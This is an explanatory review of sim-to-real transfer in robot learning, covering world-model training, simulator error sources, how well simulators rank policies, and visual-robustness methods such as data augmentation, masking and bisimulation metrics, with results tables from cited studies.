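A world model instead learns its dynamics from recordings. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) points out that methods based on learned dynamics are especially sensitive to the reality gap. One established remedy is to start short simulated runs from recorded states. If a model has a 1% chance of a serious error at each step, 95% of five-step runs avoid one, but only 37% of hundred-step runs do.

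Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, trained a robot policy inside a world model that generates video. The policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It had already learned from human demonstrations. Training then repeated four steps:

1. Start from one real image and an instruction, such as "open the drawer".
2. Let the policy make eight attempts of up to 40 steps each. After each group of actions, the world model generates the images that should follow.
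3. Ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, whether each attempt succeeded. Success earns 1 and failure 0.
4. Subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divide by the standard deviation, and make the actions in above-average attempts more likely.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.6 and each failure about −0.5. If all eight have the same result, the group is left out, because it gives no basis for comparison.

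The table shows success rates on a real arm, over about 50 trials per task.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Further training in SIMPLER | Further training in world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put eggplant in blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put eggplant in yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The world model did better on three tasks, although only SIMPLER's training included reconstructions of the test scenes. Physics quality was not the only difference, however, because the policy completed most tasks so rarely in SIMPLER that Sharma and colleagues had to reward partial progress there. The world model needed little data from the new scene, but it had already learned from a large collection of robot recordings.

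When Sharma and colleagues trained the policy further from a single image, the first from the drawer test, its success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but its performance on other tasks generally fell.

A policy trained this way can also learn to exploit the world model's errors. If the model sometimes shows the eggplant landing in the basket after a near miss, training will reward near misses. A wrong judgement by GPT-4o has the same effect. The risk remains even when training starts only from familiar images, because the policy's new actions can lead to situations the recordings do not cover. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran policies on the real arm, collected about 100 trajectories per task and used them to update the world model. Policies trained in the updated model closed the real drawer in 95% of trials.

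## How well do policies trained in simulation work on physical robots?

Results on physical robots depend heavily on the task. Policies trained in simulation to walk usually work on real robots, but those trained to handle objects succeed in anywhere from 10% to 90% of real trials.

### Where simulators go wrong

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to many separate simplifications, each with its own typical failure. The table lists the main ones.

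| Part of the system | What simulators usually assume | What can happen on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Objects touch at single points or press like simple springs | A grasp slips or becomes unstable |
| Friction, mass and inertia | The engineer's values are right | Movements overshoot or fall short |
| Materials | Objects and robot parts are perfectly rigid | The policy behaves unexpectedly with soft objects |
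| Motors | They respond at once and in proportion to the command | Movements are jerky, late or unstable, especially at speed |
| Communication | Messages arrive without delay or loss | The robot freezes, slows down or jerks |
| Battery | The voltage never drops | Fast movements lack torque |
| Sensors | Lenses are ideal and noise follows a simple random pattern | The policy fails on distorted images or on noise that persists |
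| Numerical integration | Motion advances in small separate steps | Small errors build up over a long task |

The last row concerns numerical error. The simplest integration method treats speed and force as constant within each time step. For a frictionless spring that oscillates at 10 radians per second, steps of 0.01 seconds make the oscillation grow by about 64% in one second, when it should not grow at all. Steps of 0.001 seconds reduce the error to 5% but take ten times as much computation. Better methods avoid most of this error.

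Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap from the *performance gap*, the difference between the return a policy earns in simulation and the return it earns on the robot:

performance gap(π) = |return of π in simulation − return of π on the robot|

The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is not. For example, a simulator of the one-dimensional system x′ = 1.2x + u might leave out a one-step delay in the real controller's measurements. The controller u = −kx with k = 1.2 removes the whole error in one simulated step, but on the robot it produces oscillations that grow by about 10% per step. With k = 0.8, 40% of the error remains after each simulated step, but on the robot, with the same delay, the oscillations shrink by about 11% per step, so the controller still stabilises the system.

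A policy that fails both in simulation and on the physical robot has no performance gap between the two, so the gap should be reported together with the return on the robot. The generalisation gap should likewise be reported with the test return.

Making a simulator's physics more accurate is not always the best way to improve the resulting controller. Aljalbout and colleagues describe work in which tuning the simulator's parameters for the controller's performance worked better than planning with the most likely parameter values.

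### Walking and flying

The robot company Figure trained a walking controller for its humanoid by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how thousands of simulated robots with different physical parameters practised walking on varied ground and coping with trips, slips and shoves. They accumulated years of simulated experience in a few hours of computing. Part of the reward was for following examples of human walking. On the real robot, a control loop corrects the motor torques roughly a thousand times a second to compensate for errors in the simulated motors.

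Ten of the robots then walked using the same network without further tuning. The company doesn't report how many times they fell, so the demonstration doesn't show how reliable the controller is. Kumar and colleagues' trials are better evidence. Their four-legged robot succeeded at least 70% of the time on most types of difficult ground.

Policies trained in simulation have also succeeded in drone racing. In 2023, a controller called Swift, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its developers had used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator. In later work that Aljalbout and colleagues review, researchers trained a vision-based racing drone with a world model that could use the simulator's true state during training. Errors in simulated contact hardly affect a drone in flight because it touches only air.

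### Why a floor is easier than a hammer

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, passes on an explanation from Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, that "the floor doesn't do anything." A solid floor is easy to simulate because it stays where it is whatever the robot does. A hammer moves in the hand, and its movement depends on every force between the fingers and the handle. A policy can learn a grip that works only because the simulated friction is slightly wrong.

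Walking also tolerates small errors. A foot that lands a centimetre from its target can usually still support the robot, which can correct its balance with the next step. Many walking policies need no camera, so they avoid the visual part of the reality gap. Figure's controller, for example, uses measurements of the robot's own joints and movement.

Assembling tightly fitting parts requires much more accuracy. The best controller that Yamamori and colleagues tested kept a real robot hand within 1.3 mm of its simulated path on average. That is accurate enough to push a box to within 3 cm of a target, but a peg with half a millimetre of clearance would probably jam. The policy would have to find the hole by touch, and contact forces are among the things that simulators model least accurately.

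Soft objects are also difficult because their shape changes. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a rope or a shirt can take countless shapes. Lee lists a rope, a half-full glass of wine and a balloon among the things that nobody can yet simulate well enough for training. SimOpt did handle a peg on a soft rope, but it used trials on the real robot to fit the simulator. Even rigid objects can be hard when they move within the hand. OpenAI's robot hand finished the full Rubik's cube sequence in only two of ten trials.

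### Picking up and placing objects

Most of the recent policies for handling objects learn from simulated data by *imitation* rather than reinforcement learning. A person or a program controls the simulated robot, and a network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. These policies face the same reality gap, but their performance does not show how well reinforcement learning in simulation would have worked.

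Many of these policies are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five policies trained on simulated data had an average success rate of 25% over four tasks on a real arm, with ten trials per task. It put a banana on a plate in 40% of trials and poured from a scoop into a bowl in 30%, but hung a mug on a rack in only 10%. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of 35%, also with ten trials per task, after training on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task.

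A much larger and more varied set of simulated data gave far better results. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes 1.7 million simulated demonstrations, which a scripted planner produced in a collection of more than 200,000 indoor scenes. The planner had access to the position of every object and repeated each task until an attempt succeeded. Lighting, surfaces, camera positions, friction and inertia varied between demonstrations.

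The main policy then succeeded in 79.2% of 120 pick-and-place trials across four real environments it had never seen. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded in 39.2%. The two networks differ, so the team also trained a copy of π0, an older Physical Intelligence model, on the simulated data alone. It scored 46.5%, well above the original π0, which suggests that the data account for much of the gain.

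Opening doors was harder. A version of the policy specialised for this task grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, although hardware faults also interfered.

*Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) reports the highest success rate among these results. Its policy, trained entirely in simulation, succeeded in 21 of 24 trials on real arms, with layouts quite unlike those in training. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 96%. The policy also received a geometric description of the scene instead of having to interpret raw images, which avoids a large part of the visual gap between simulation and reality.

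### Walking and handling objects together

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid for tasks that combine both skills. It had to walk to a table and put a banana in a basket, squat for a hat and carry it to a cabinet, and carry a fruit basket to a stool after kicking a cabinet door shut. These policies also learned by imitation. The team produced the training data in four steps:

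1. Film the room with a smartphone and rebuild it as a simulated scene.
2. Have a person steer the simulated robot through each task 15 times.
3. Change the layout, adapt the recorded movements to it and run them in the physics simulator.
4. If the robot stops slightly away from the planned spot, move the relevant objects by the same amount and run the movements again. Keep only successful runs.

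In step 4, the program changes the scene to suit the robot's error, which is possible only in simulation. In one test, leaving out this adjustment cut the share of usable runs from 61% to 16%.

The table shows successes on the real robot in the layout where people collected the real demonstrations. Every policy started from the same pretrained model, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7.

| Training data for each task | Banana | Hat | Fruit basket | Average |
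|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 47% |
| 100 simulated demonstrations | 7 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 43% |
| 800 simulated demonstrations | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 67% |

Yang and colleagues found that simulated demonstrations were about as useful as the same number of real ones. They then changed the robot's starting point, the pick-up and put-down locations, and the object and its destination. Across 100 trials, policies trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for policies trained on 100 real ones.

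This second comparison is uneven because the 800 simulated demonstrations covered the changed layouts and the 100 real ones did not. The result shows that simulation can widen the range of training conditions without more work on the robot, but not that simulated data help a policy outside that range, or that 800 real demonstrations in the same layouts would have done worse.

In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues separated errors in the simulated images from errors in the simulated movements. They trained a policy on 25 real demonstrations, with the banana in one part of the table, and 25 simulated ones, with it in another. The policy succeeded in four of five trials in the area with real demonstrations and two of five in the other. They then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and replaced the simulated images with what its camera recorded, keeping the original commands.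 A policy trained on the modified data succeeded in all ten trials. Each policy had only ten trials, but the results suggest that the simulated movements transferred well and that the simulated images were the main problem.

Liu and colleagues divided the work in a similar way on their three-armed humanoid. They used reinforcement learning in simulation to train the controllers that move and balance the body, and these ran on the hardware without tuning. For vision-based tasks, they added a second policy that learned from demonstrations on the real robot and chose targets for the arms.

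### Does a simulator pick the better policy?

Real trials are slow, so engineers want to compare policies in simulation and take only the best one to the robot. Researchers measure how well this works in three ways. The *Pearson correlation* is close to 1 if real success rates rise in a straight line with simulated ones. The *Spearman correlation* compares only the order of the policies. The *mean maximum rank violation* measures how serious the simulator's ranking errors are. To calculate it, researchers find the largest gap in real success rate between each policy and any policy the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then average these gaps over all policies.

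*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five policies in a simulator and on a cheap 3D-printed arm, using the same 45 layouts in both. None of the policies had been trained on real data from the test set-up. One was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote code to move the arm and used another of the five policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

| Policy | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
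| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The policies rank in the same order in both columns, so the Spearman correlation is 1.00. The Pearson correlation is 0.90. Some of this agreement is luck, because the last two policies differ by a single success on the real arm. The simulated success rates were 9 to 31 points too high, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place.

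Other simulators underestimate real performance. In *SimFoundry* (2026), the π0 model stacked dishes in 100% of real trials but only 34% of simulated ones. The Pearson correlations between simulated and real results were nevertheless between 0.88 and 0.92 for three tasks, though each was calculated from only three policies. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that the better of two policies in simulation was also better on the real robot in eight of nine comparisons, but simulated success rates differed from real ones by an average of 31 percentage points.

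The largest of these comparisons, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), has less favourable results. It compares three simulators with 1,115 real trials of five policies, under changes to the images, layout, instructions and objects.

| Simulator | Average Spearman correlation | Average rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.060 |
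| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 |

With only five policies, a random order reaches a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so a single value of 0.7 would be weak evidence. The correlations also vary widely between kinds of change, which the averages don't show. VLA-Arena ordered the policies perfectly when the instructions changed, but its correlation was zero when the images changed. A simulator that ranks policies reliably under one kind of change may therefore fail to do so under another.

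Giving each policy a little extra training in REALM before testing it there raised the average correlation to 0.875, probably by reducing the penalty for policies that were merely unused to simulated images. Too much extra training can lower the correlation, because the policies memorise fixed movements.

How well simulation predicts real performance also seems to depend on how varied the tests are. In *LocoManiLab*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that three policies tested on three closely matched tasks ranked similarly in simulation and on a real humanoid. But *AnyRank* (2026) reports that existing simulators and video world models predict real performance only weakly over large and diverse sets of starting conditions.

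Yang and colleagues found that two policies ranked differently on the robot and in the simulator. The policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded slightly more often on the robot (8 of 20 trials against 7 of 20), while the one trained on 100 simulated demonstrations did better in the simulator (39 of 100 against 31 of 100). A difference of one success in 20 means little, but a policy tested in the simulator where it trained has an obvious advantage over one trained elsewhere.

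Together, these studies support using a carefully matched simulator to discard clearly worse policies, but not to predict how often a robot will succeed or to choose between two policies with similar scores.

### Simulated or real data?

Researchers disagree about which source of experience will make general-purpose robots reliable. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to develop as language models did, first by imitating large amounts of data and then by improving through reinforcement learning. Robot models trained by imitation are still unreliable, and Vedder thinks that having people correct them by hand on every new task is unworkable. Reinforcement learning would let them improve by trial and error, and Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" that this training will take place in traditional physics simulators built from real scenes.

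The start-up World Labs argues for a similar approach in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), saying that one physical task can become many controllable simulated ones. World Labs has a commercial interest, since it acquired SceniX, a company that builds such simulations, in July 2026.

Lee doubts that simulation can provide most of the data needed to train robots. Lee thinks that most economically valuable tasks resemble hammering more than walking, and that companies will have to collect real data for them, which is slower and more expensive than simulating it. This is a major reason Lee does not expect general-purpose robots to be ready for widespread commercial use in the next few years.

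*From Generalists to Specialists*, by researchers at the University of Southern California, makes a related case for robots that learn from their own experience in the place where they work. It argues that human videos and simulated data rarely contain the details of the exact scene or the precise movements that a new task needs. It also cites the robotics researcher Sergey Levine, who calls real robot data "indispensable" for models that generalise.

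The *MolmoB0T* results weaken the claim that real data are always necessary, at least for picking and placing rigid objects. They do not address Lee's objection about ropes and liquids, and they provide little evidence about Vedder's proposal because the MolmoB0T policies learned by imitation. Sharma and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to that proposal because they used reinforcement learning to improve a policy first trained on demonstrations. Training in SIMPLER, a traditional simulator, made that policy much better at moving an eggplant, but training in a learned world model helped more.

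## Why does a changed background or camera angle break a policy, and what does data augmentation repair?

Yang and colleagues' banana experiment suggested that simulated images can cause more trouble than simulated movements. To study visual failures separately, researchers use simulators that let them change the images without changing the physics or the rewards.

### Control tasks with distractors

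Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, added three kinds of distractor to six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated problems such as making a two-legged figure walk or swinging up a pole on a cart:

- **Background.** Real videos replace the plain backdrop.
- **Colour.** The colour of every object shifts by a random amount.
- **Camera.** The camera moves around the scene, tilts, and changes its distance.

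Each distractor can stay fixed for an episode or change from frame to frame. The "easy" setting uses four videos and camera angles within 9° of a reference view, while the "medium" setting uses eight videos and angles within 18°. The table gives average returns out of 1,000 when all three distractors change from frame to frame in both training and testing. SAC and QT-Opt are standard algorithms, and RAD is a method that randomly crops the images.

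| Method | No distractors | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 98 | 86 |
| SAC with RAD | 836 | 270 | 89 |
| QT-Opt with RAD | 820 | 343 | 103 |

These scores date from 2021. In the medium setting, the agents barely beat a "blind" agent whose camera pointed away from the scene. In that setting, SAC with RAD kept 45% of its original score with camera motion alone, 71% with colour changes alone and 81% with video backgrounds alone. If these effects were independent, it would have kept about 26% with all three combined, but it kept 11%.

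### A new background or a moved camera?

Whether a changed background or camera angle does more harm depends on what the agent trained on. Stone and colleagues first tested agents trained without distractors. The best of these lost half their score when a new background made up less than a tenth of the blended backdrop. Camera changes halved the score only when the angles ranged up to 18°.

For agents trained with moving distractors at medium difficulty, camera motion was clearly worse than changed backgrounds (45% of their score, against 81%). With distractors that stayed fixed during an episode, however, SAC with RAD did worse with changed backgrounds (46% of its score, against 58% with camera changes).

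An agent can learn to ignore a changed background because the robot and the target stay where they were in the image, whereas a moved camera changes the position, size and shape of everything the agent needs. This likely explains why a moved camera is harder to handle. If someone knocks a robot arm's camera and turns it by 10°, a box one metre away appears where a box about 18 cm to the side would have appeared before. A policy that translates image positions directly into table positions will miss it. To reach the box, the policy has to compare its position with the arm or the table edge, or work out where the camera is. If the camera keeps moving, the policy must also separate the box's motion from the camera's.

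### Why reward is a weak guide

Song and colleagues showed that training can leave a policy relying on irrelevant inputs. Pixels that never change in training cause a similar problem. Suppose a network estimates the return from the position of the box, then adds 4 times the brightness of the wall and subtracts 2. If the brightness is always 0.5 in training, the added and subtracted amounts cancel and the estimate can be exact. There is then no error to correct, so training leaves the 4 in place. If the brightness later changes to 0.9, the estimate becomes 1.6 too high. If the error differs between actions, the policy may choose the wrong action.

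Varying the background during training exposes such errors slowly, because the agent gets only one reward per step to judge an input that typically contains 63,504 numbers (three colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels). Stone and colleagues found that more training videos improved performance on unseen videos only up to a point. The next section covers methods that use rewards and dynamics together to learn what matters. Data augmentation instead relies on the designer to know which features of the image are irrelevant to the task.

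### Small shifts

The designer alters the training images in ways that should leave the best action unchanged, and trains the network to give the same answer for each version. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, state the condition exactly. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. A transformation f is *optimality-invariant* if, for every state and action,

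Q(f(s), a) = Q(s, a)

Rotating the image can break this condition. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent that earns reward for moving right.

Kostrikov and colleagues' method, DrQ, uses small shifts:

1. Store the agent's images, actions and rewards unaltered.
2. Each time training draws a stored image, add a 4-pixel border by repeating the edge pixels, then cut out a window of the original size at a random position. This gives 81 possible shifts.
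3. Calculate a target for Q, the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, and average it over two shifted copies of the next image.
4. Train the network to output this target for two shifted copies of the current image.

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAD, which leaves out the averaging and changes only the images. RAD crops all the frames in an input the same way so that a stationary box doesn't seem to jump. Laskin and colleagues tried ten kinds of augmentation and found that random crops and shifts helped most on the control tasks. After 500,000 steps, a simulated walker scored 918 with RAD and 42 without it. An agent that received the joint positions and speeds directly scored 948.

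Those scores come from the training environment, and small shifts seem to help mainly by making learning more stable. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) points out that the camera in these tasks is fixed relative to the agent, so learning to tolerate shifts should bring little benefit. In one running task, an agent without shifts made no consistent progress, but switching the shifts off after the first 500,000 steps slightly improved the final result.

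### Why strong augmentation upsets learning

Preparing a policy for new colours and backgrounds takes stronger augmentations. Two common ones are *random convolution*, which changes the image's colours with a randomly chosen filter, and *random overlay*, which blends the image with an unrelated photograph.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, explain why these augmentations often make training fail. DrQ and RAD augment the next image as well as the current one, so the target depends on the random change. Suppose the next state has a true value of 50, but the network has not yet learned to ignore colour and estimates 40 for a green version and 60 for a blue one. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the same action in the same state gets a target of 39.6 or 59.4, depending on the colour. The network learns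 from these targets and then helps to produce the next ones, so errors can compound. Altered images can also dominate training before the network has learned the task from normal ones.

Their method, SVEA, makes three changes:

1. Calculate the target y from the next image without strong augmentation.
2. Train Q on the original current image and on a strongly augmented copy, with the same target for both:

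loss = ½(Q(s, a) − y)² + ½(Q(f(s), a) − y)²

3. Train the policy only on images without strong augmentation. The policy uses the same image encoder as Q, so it still benefits from what the encoder learns.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduces SODA, which separates policy learning from augmentation. Reinforcement learning uses only images without strong augmentation, so the augmentation adds no noise to the value targets. In alternate updates, the encoder receives a strongly augmented image, and a small network learns to predict the features that a slowly updated copy of the encoder extracts from the original. This trains the encoder to discard whatever the augmentation added.

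Hansen and colleagues trained agents in one fixed scene and tested them with new colours or video backgrounds. Averaging their results over five control tasks gives:

| Method | New colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ, small shifts only | 603 | 578 |
| SODA, random convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA, random overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA, random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA, random overlay | 889 | 848 |

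The choice of augmentation mattered about as much as the choice of method. Agents trained with random convolution handled new colours well but videos much less well. Overlays, which blend the scene with a photograph, worked for both tests, even though the blended scene looks nothing like a recoloured one. Hansen and Wang suggest that overlays cover more kinds of variation than random convolution, such as textures and local colour changes.

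Hansen and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to push a cube to a red mark, then tested it with the camera, colours, lighting and background all varied together. DrQ succeeded in 76% of training episodes and 26% of test episodes. Adding random convolution to DrQ reduced these rates to 13% and 12%. SVEA with the same augmentation reached 72% and 48%, so it generalised much better than DrQ but still failed in more than half of the test episodes.

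### Randomised rendering

Data augmentation edits an existing image, whereas a simulator can re-render the scene with different lighting, materials or camera positions, so shadows and perspective change correctly. Varying the scene in this way is the visual form of domain randomisation.

Randomising colours during training can make reinforcement learning harder, just as strong augmentation can. In Hansen and Wang's version of the pushing task, it reduced SAC's training return from 14.5 to 9.3. The return on new colours barely changed (7.8 against 7.2), even though the agent had trained on the same range of colours. The return with video backgrounds rose from 0.9 to 7.0, but results varied widely between runs. SODA with overlays did better on both tests, scoring 18.0 on new colours and 13.9 with video backgrounds.

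Randomised rendering looks more useful when a policy learns by imitation, because imitation avoids noisy value targets. In *VLK*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned real rooms, generated movements for a Unitree G1 humanoid inside the scans, and rendered what its head camera would see. They trained a policy to predict the movements from the images and tested it on simulated walking tasks under changed lighting and camera conditions.

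| Randomised during training | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Camera only | 48% |
| Lighting only | 87% |
| Lighting and camera | 90% |

Lighting accounts for nearly all of the gain. However, the training cameras moved by at most 2 cm and turned by at most 3°, which covers a slightly misplaced camera but not a new viewpoint. On the real robot, the policy trained with full randomisation walked to the right object in 39 of 40 trials. Wang and colleagues did not report real trials without randomisation, so it is unclear how much randomisation helped on the real robot.

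### Hiding the irrelevant parts

Another approach removes the distracting pixels before the policy uses the image. *DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a depth camera, which measures distances and is largely unaffected by colour and lighting. A small network turns the depth image into a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, which multiply the pixels of the colour image. The mask network learns from the same error as Q, so it should keep the pixels that help predict the return.

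Pham and colleagues used the RL-ViGen benchmark to test agents on four simulated arm tasks at three levels of visual change. Their agent, DeGuV, kept 82.5% of its training return on average, compared with 43.1% for SVEA and 45.7% for MaDi, which learns its mask from the colour image. In one lifting task, DeGuV's mask let through about 16% of the image under both mild and severe changes, while MaDi's let through 76% under mild changes and 54% under severe ones.

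The results varied widely between runs. DeGuV also combines its mask with SVEA and another training objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of masking. Pham and colleagues also ran the policy on a real robot arm but did not report its success rate.

A mask is dangerous if it hides something the robot could hit. For example, a pot between a chopping board and a pan has nothing to do with the instruction to move a pepper, but the arm must go around it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, deal with this by removing unfamiliar objects temporarily. Their robot chooses between candidate plans by using a world model to predict the images that would follow each one:

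1. The world model predicts the result of a simple test movement.
2. GPT-4o looks for objects that warp or vanish in the prediction, a sign that the world model has not learned about them.
3. Other programs cut these objects out of the current image and fill in the gaps.
4. The world model predicts the result of each plan from the cleaned image.
5. A program pastes the objects back into the predictions at the right depth, and GPT-4o or a similar model rejects any plan in which the arm would run into them.

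This raised the success rate by up to three times with unfamiliar objects on a real toy kitchen table. The method handles only objects that stay still, and it depends on several large models working correctly while the robot waits.

### Borrowing an encoder

An image encoder trained from reward alone can overfit severely. When Hansen and colleagues replaced DrQ's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a more flexible architecture, the arm succeeded at pushing in 73% of training episodes but only 5% of test episodes.

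An alternative is to freeze an encoder pretrained on a huge collection of images and train only the policy or world model that uses its output. The encoder's training images cover far more kinds of lighting and background than any robot data set, and because its weights are fixed, training on reward cannot introduce new shortcuts into it.

A network trained on top of a general-purpose visual encoder can still fail. Chen and colleagues' world model predicts in the feature space of one such encoder, DINOv2, and unfamiliar objects still corrupted its predictions. In one case, the pepper that the robot was supposed to pick up disappeared from the prediction. The encoder may well represent a new pot accurately, but the prediction network was trained on only 500 trajectories, which did not include those features.

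Full-scale pretraining does not guarantee robustness. Wang and colleagues started from the pretrained model π0.5 and got only 41% without randomised rendering. But they retrained the whole model, which could have weakened what it learned in pretraining, so the result doesn't show how a frozen encoder would perform.

### Telling a policy what to ignore and what to notice

Reinforcement learning is now a common way to improve vision-language-action models after imitation, and the weakness of reward as a guide to images remains. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, add explicit instructions about which changes should affect the robot's actions. Their simulated arm must put an object on a plate among other objects. For each training image o, they make two variants:

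- In the *task-preserving* variant o₁, a program keeps the pixels of the robot, target and plate, removes the other objects and replaces the background.
- In the *task-altering* variant o₂, the simulator moves or turns the target and draws the scene again.

The policy π gives a probability distribution over actions for each image. Training adds two terms to the PPO loss:

loss = PPO loss + α D(π(o), π(o₁)) − β min(c, D(π(o), π(o₂)))

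D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action distributions, and α and β weight the two added terms. The first penalises different behaviour when only the background has changed. The second rewards different behaviour when the target has moved, up to a limit c that stops the policy from exaggerating the difference.

Success rates for π0.5 under conditions outside the training range were:

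| Test condition | PPO | With invariance term | With sensitivity term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New table texture | 64% | 73% | 64% | 80% |
| New lighting | 29% | 45% | 34% | 52% |
| New target pose | 56% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| More clutter | 36% | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| Average | 46% | 59% | 48% | 63% |

The invariance term produced most of the improvement. It helped when the lighting changed, although the paired images never varied the lighting. The sensitivity term alone slightly reduced success with new target poses, perhaps because it rewards any change in behaviour, correct or not, so PPO still has to find the correct one. For OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, the two terms together raised the average from 78% to 87%.

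In a separate test, the task-preserving variant showed the same scene from another camera angle. Both methods were trained on angles from 0° to 20° and succeeded about 70% of the time within that range. At 28°, PPO's success rate fell to 21% and the new method's to 33%, so the extra term reduced the drop but didn't prevent it.

All these tests took place in simulation, where the program has an exact record of which pixels belong to which object. The main comparison is with ordinary PPO, so it does not show whether the added terms work better than training on the same altered images without them.

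### When colour matters

Both terms, like every augmentation, depend on the designer to separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones correctly. Suppose the table holds a red box and a blue box of the same shape, and the arm earns a reward of 1 for pushing the red one to the target and 0 for pushing the blue one. If the training images are recoloured at random, the boxes may still look different, but the policy can no longer tell which one was red. It picks the right box half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while a policy trained on the original colours could earn 1.

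Random convolution cut SAC's training return from 14.5 to 0.2 on Hansen and Wang's pushing task, which has a yellow cube and a red disc. Lost colour information may have contributed, but unstable training is probably the main cause, because SVEA later learned a similar task with the same augmentation. Changing the colours helps in other tasks. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), a benchmark in which agents rearrange the tiles of a picture, uses greyscale images and shuffled colour channels because these augmentations performed best in preliminary tests.

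Peng and colleagues' method reduces the danger by keeping the target's own pixels in the task-preserving image. A designer could also swap the colours of the two boxes in the task-altering image, so that training rewards the arm for changing its action, though Peng and colleagues did not test this. The swap would have to depend on the instruction, because it changes the right action for "push the red box" but not for "push the nearest box".

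## Can an agent learn to represent only what matters for its task?

An agent can try to learn which parts of an image are irrelevant by using the rewards it earns and the effects of its actions, whereas data augmentation relies on a designer to specify them. For example, a video playing on a screen behind the robot arm changes most of the pixels in every frame, but it never moves the box or changes the reward.

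### Separating the task from the noise

In a *block MDP*, a hidden state produces each image, and no two hidden states can produce the same image. An *encoder* is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a code. In a block MDP, an encoder can in principle recover the hidden state exactly. The block MDP condition fails if, for example, the arm sometimes blocks the camera's view of the box.

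Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, introduced the *exogenous block MDP*, whose hidden state consists of a task state s and noise ξ:

p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) p(ξ′ | ξ)

Suppose the hidden state has two parts, a task state s and noise, and neither influences the other. The agent's actions affect only s, and the reward depends only on s. For an agent walking beside a pond, s is its position on the path, while ducks, ripples and changing sunlight are noise. With 20 positions and 1,000 arrangements of ducks, there are 20,000 hidden states, but the agent needs to distinguish only the 20 positions. It cannot find the noise by looking for whatever is unpredictable, because a duck swimming left will probably be further left in the next frame.

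### A distance that ignores the background

Two states are *bisimilar* if they give the same rewards and lead, under every action, to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. This is very strict. As *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out, even a tiny difference in reward makes two otherwise identical states count as different. The *bisimulation metric*, from *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012), instead measures how different they are. A common form is

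d(x, y) = max_a [|R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ W_d(P(·|x, a), P(·|y, a))]

W_d is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. The formula therefore defines d in terms of itself. A computer can start with all distances at 0 and apply the formula repeatedly until they converge.

Suppose the box is either on the target, which earns 1 per step, or off it, which earns 0. Waiting leaves the box where it is, and pushing moves it onto or off the target. The wall is red or blue and changes colour with probability 0.2 at each step, whatever the arm does. With γ = 0.9, the distances are:

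| Round | Same box position, different wall | Different box position, any wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.71 |
| Limit | 0 | 10 |

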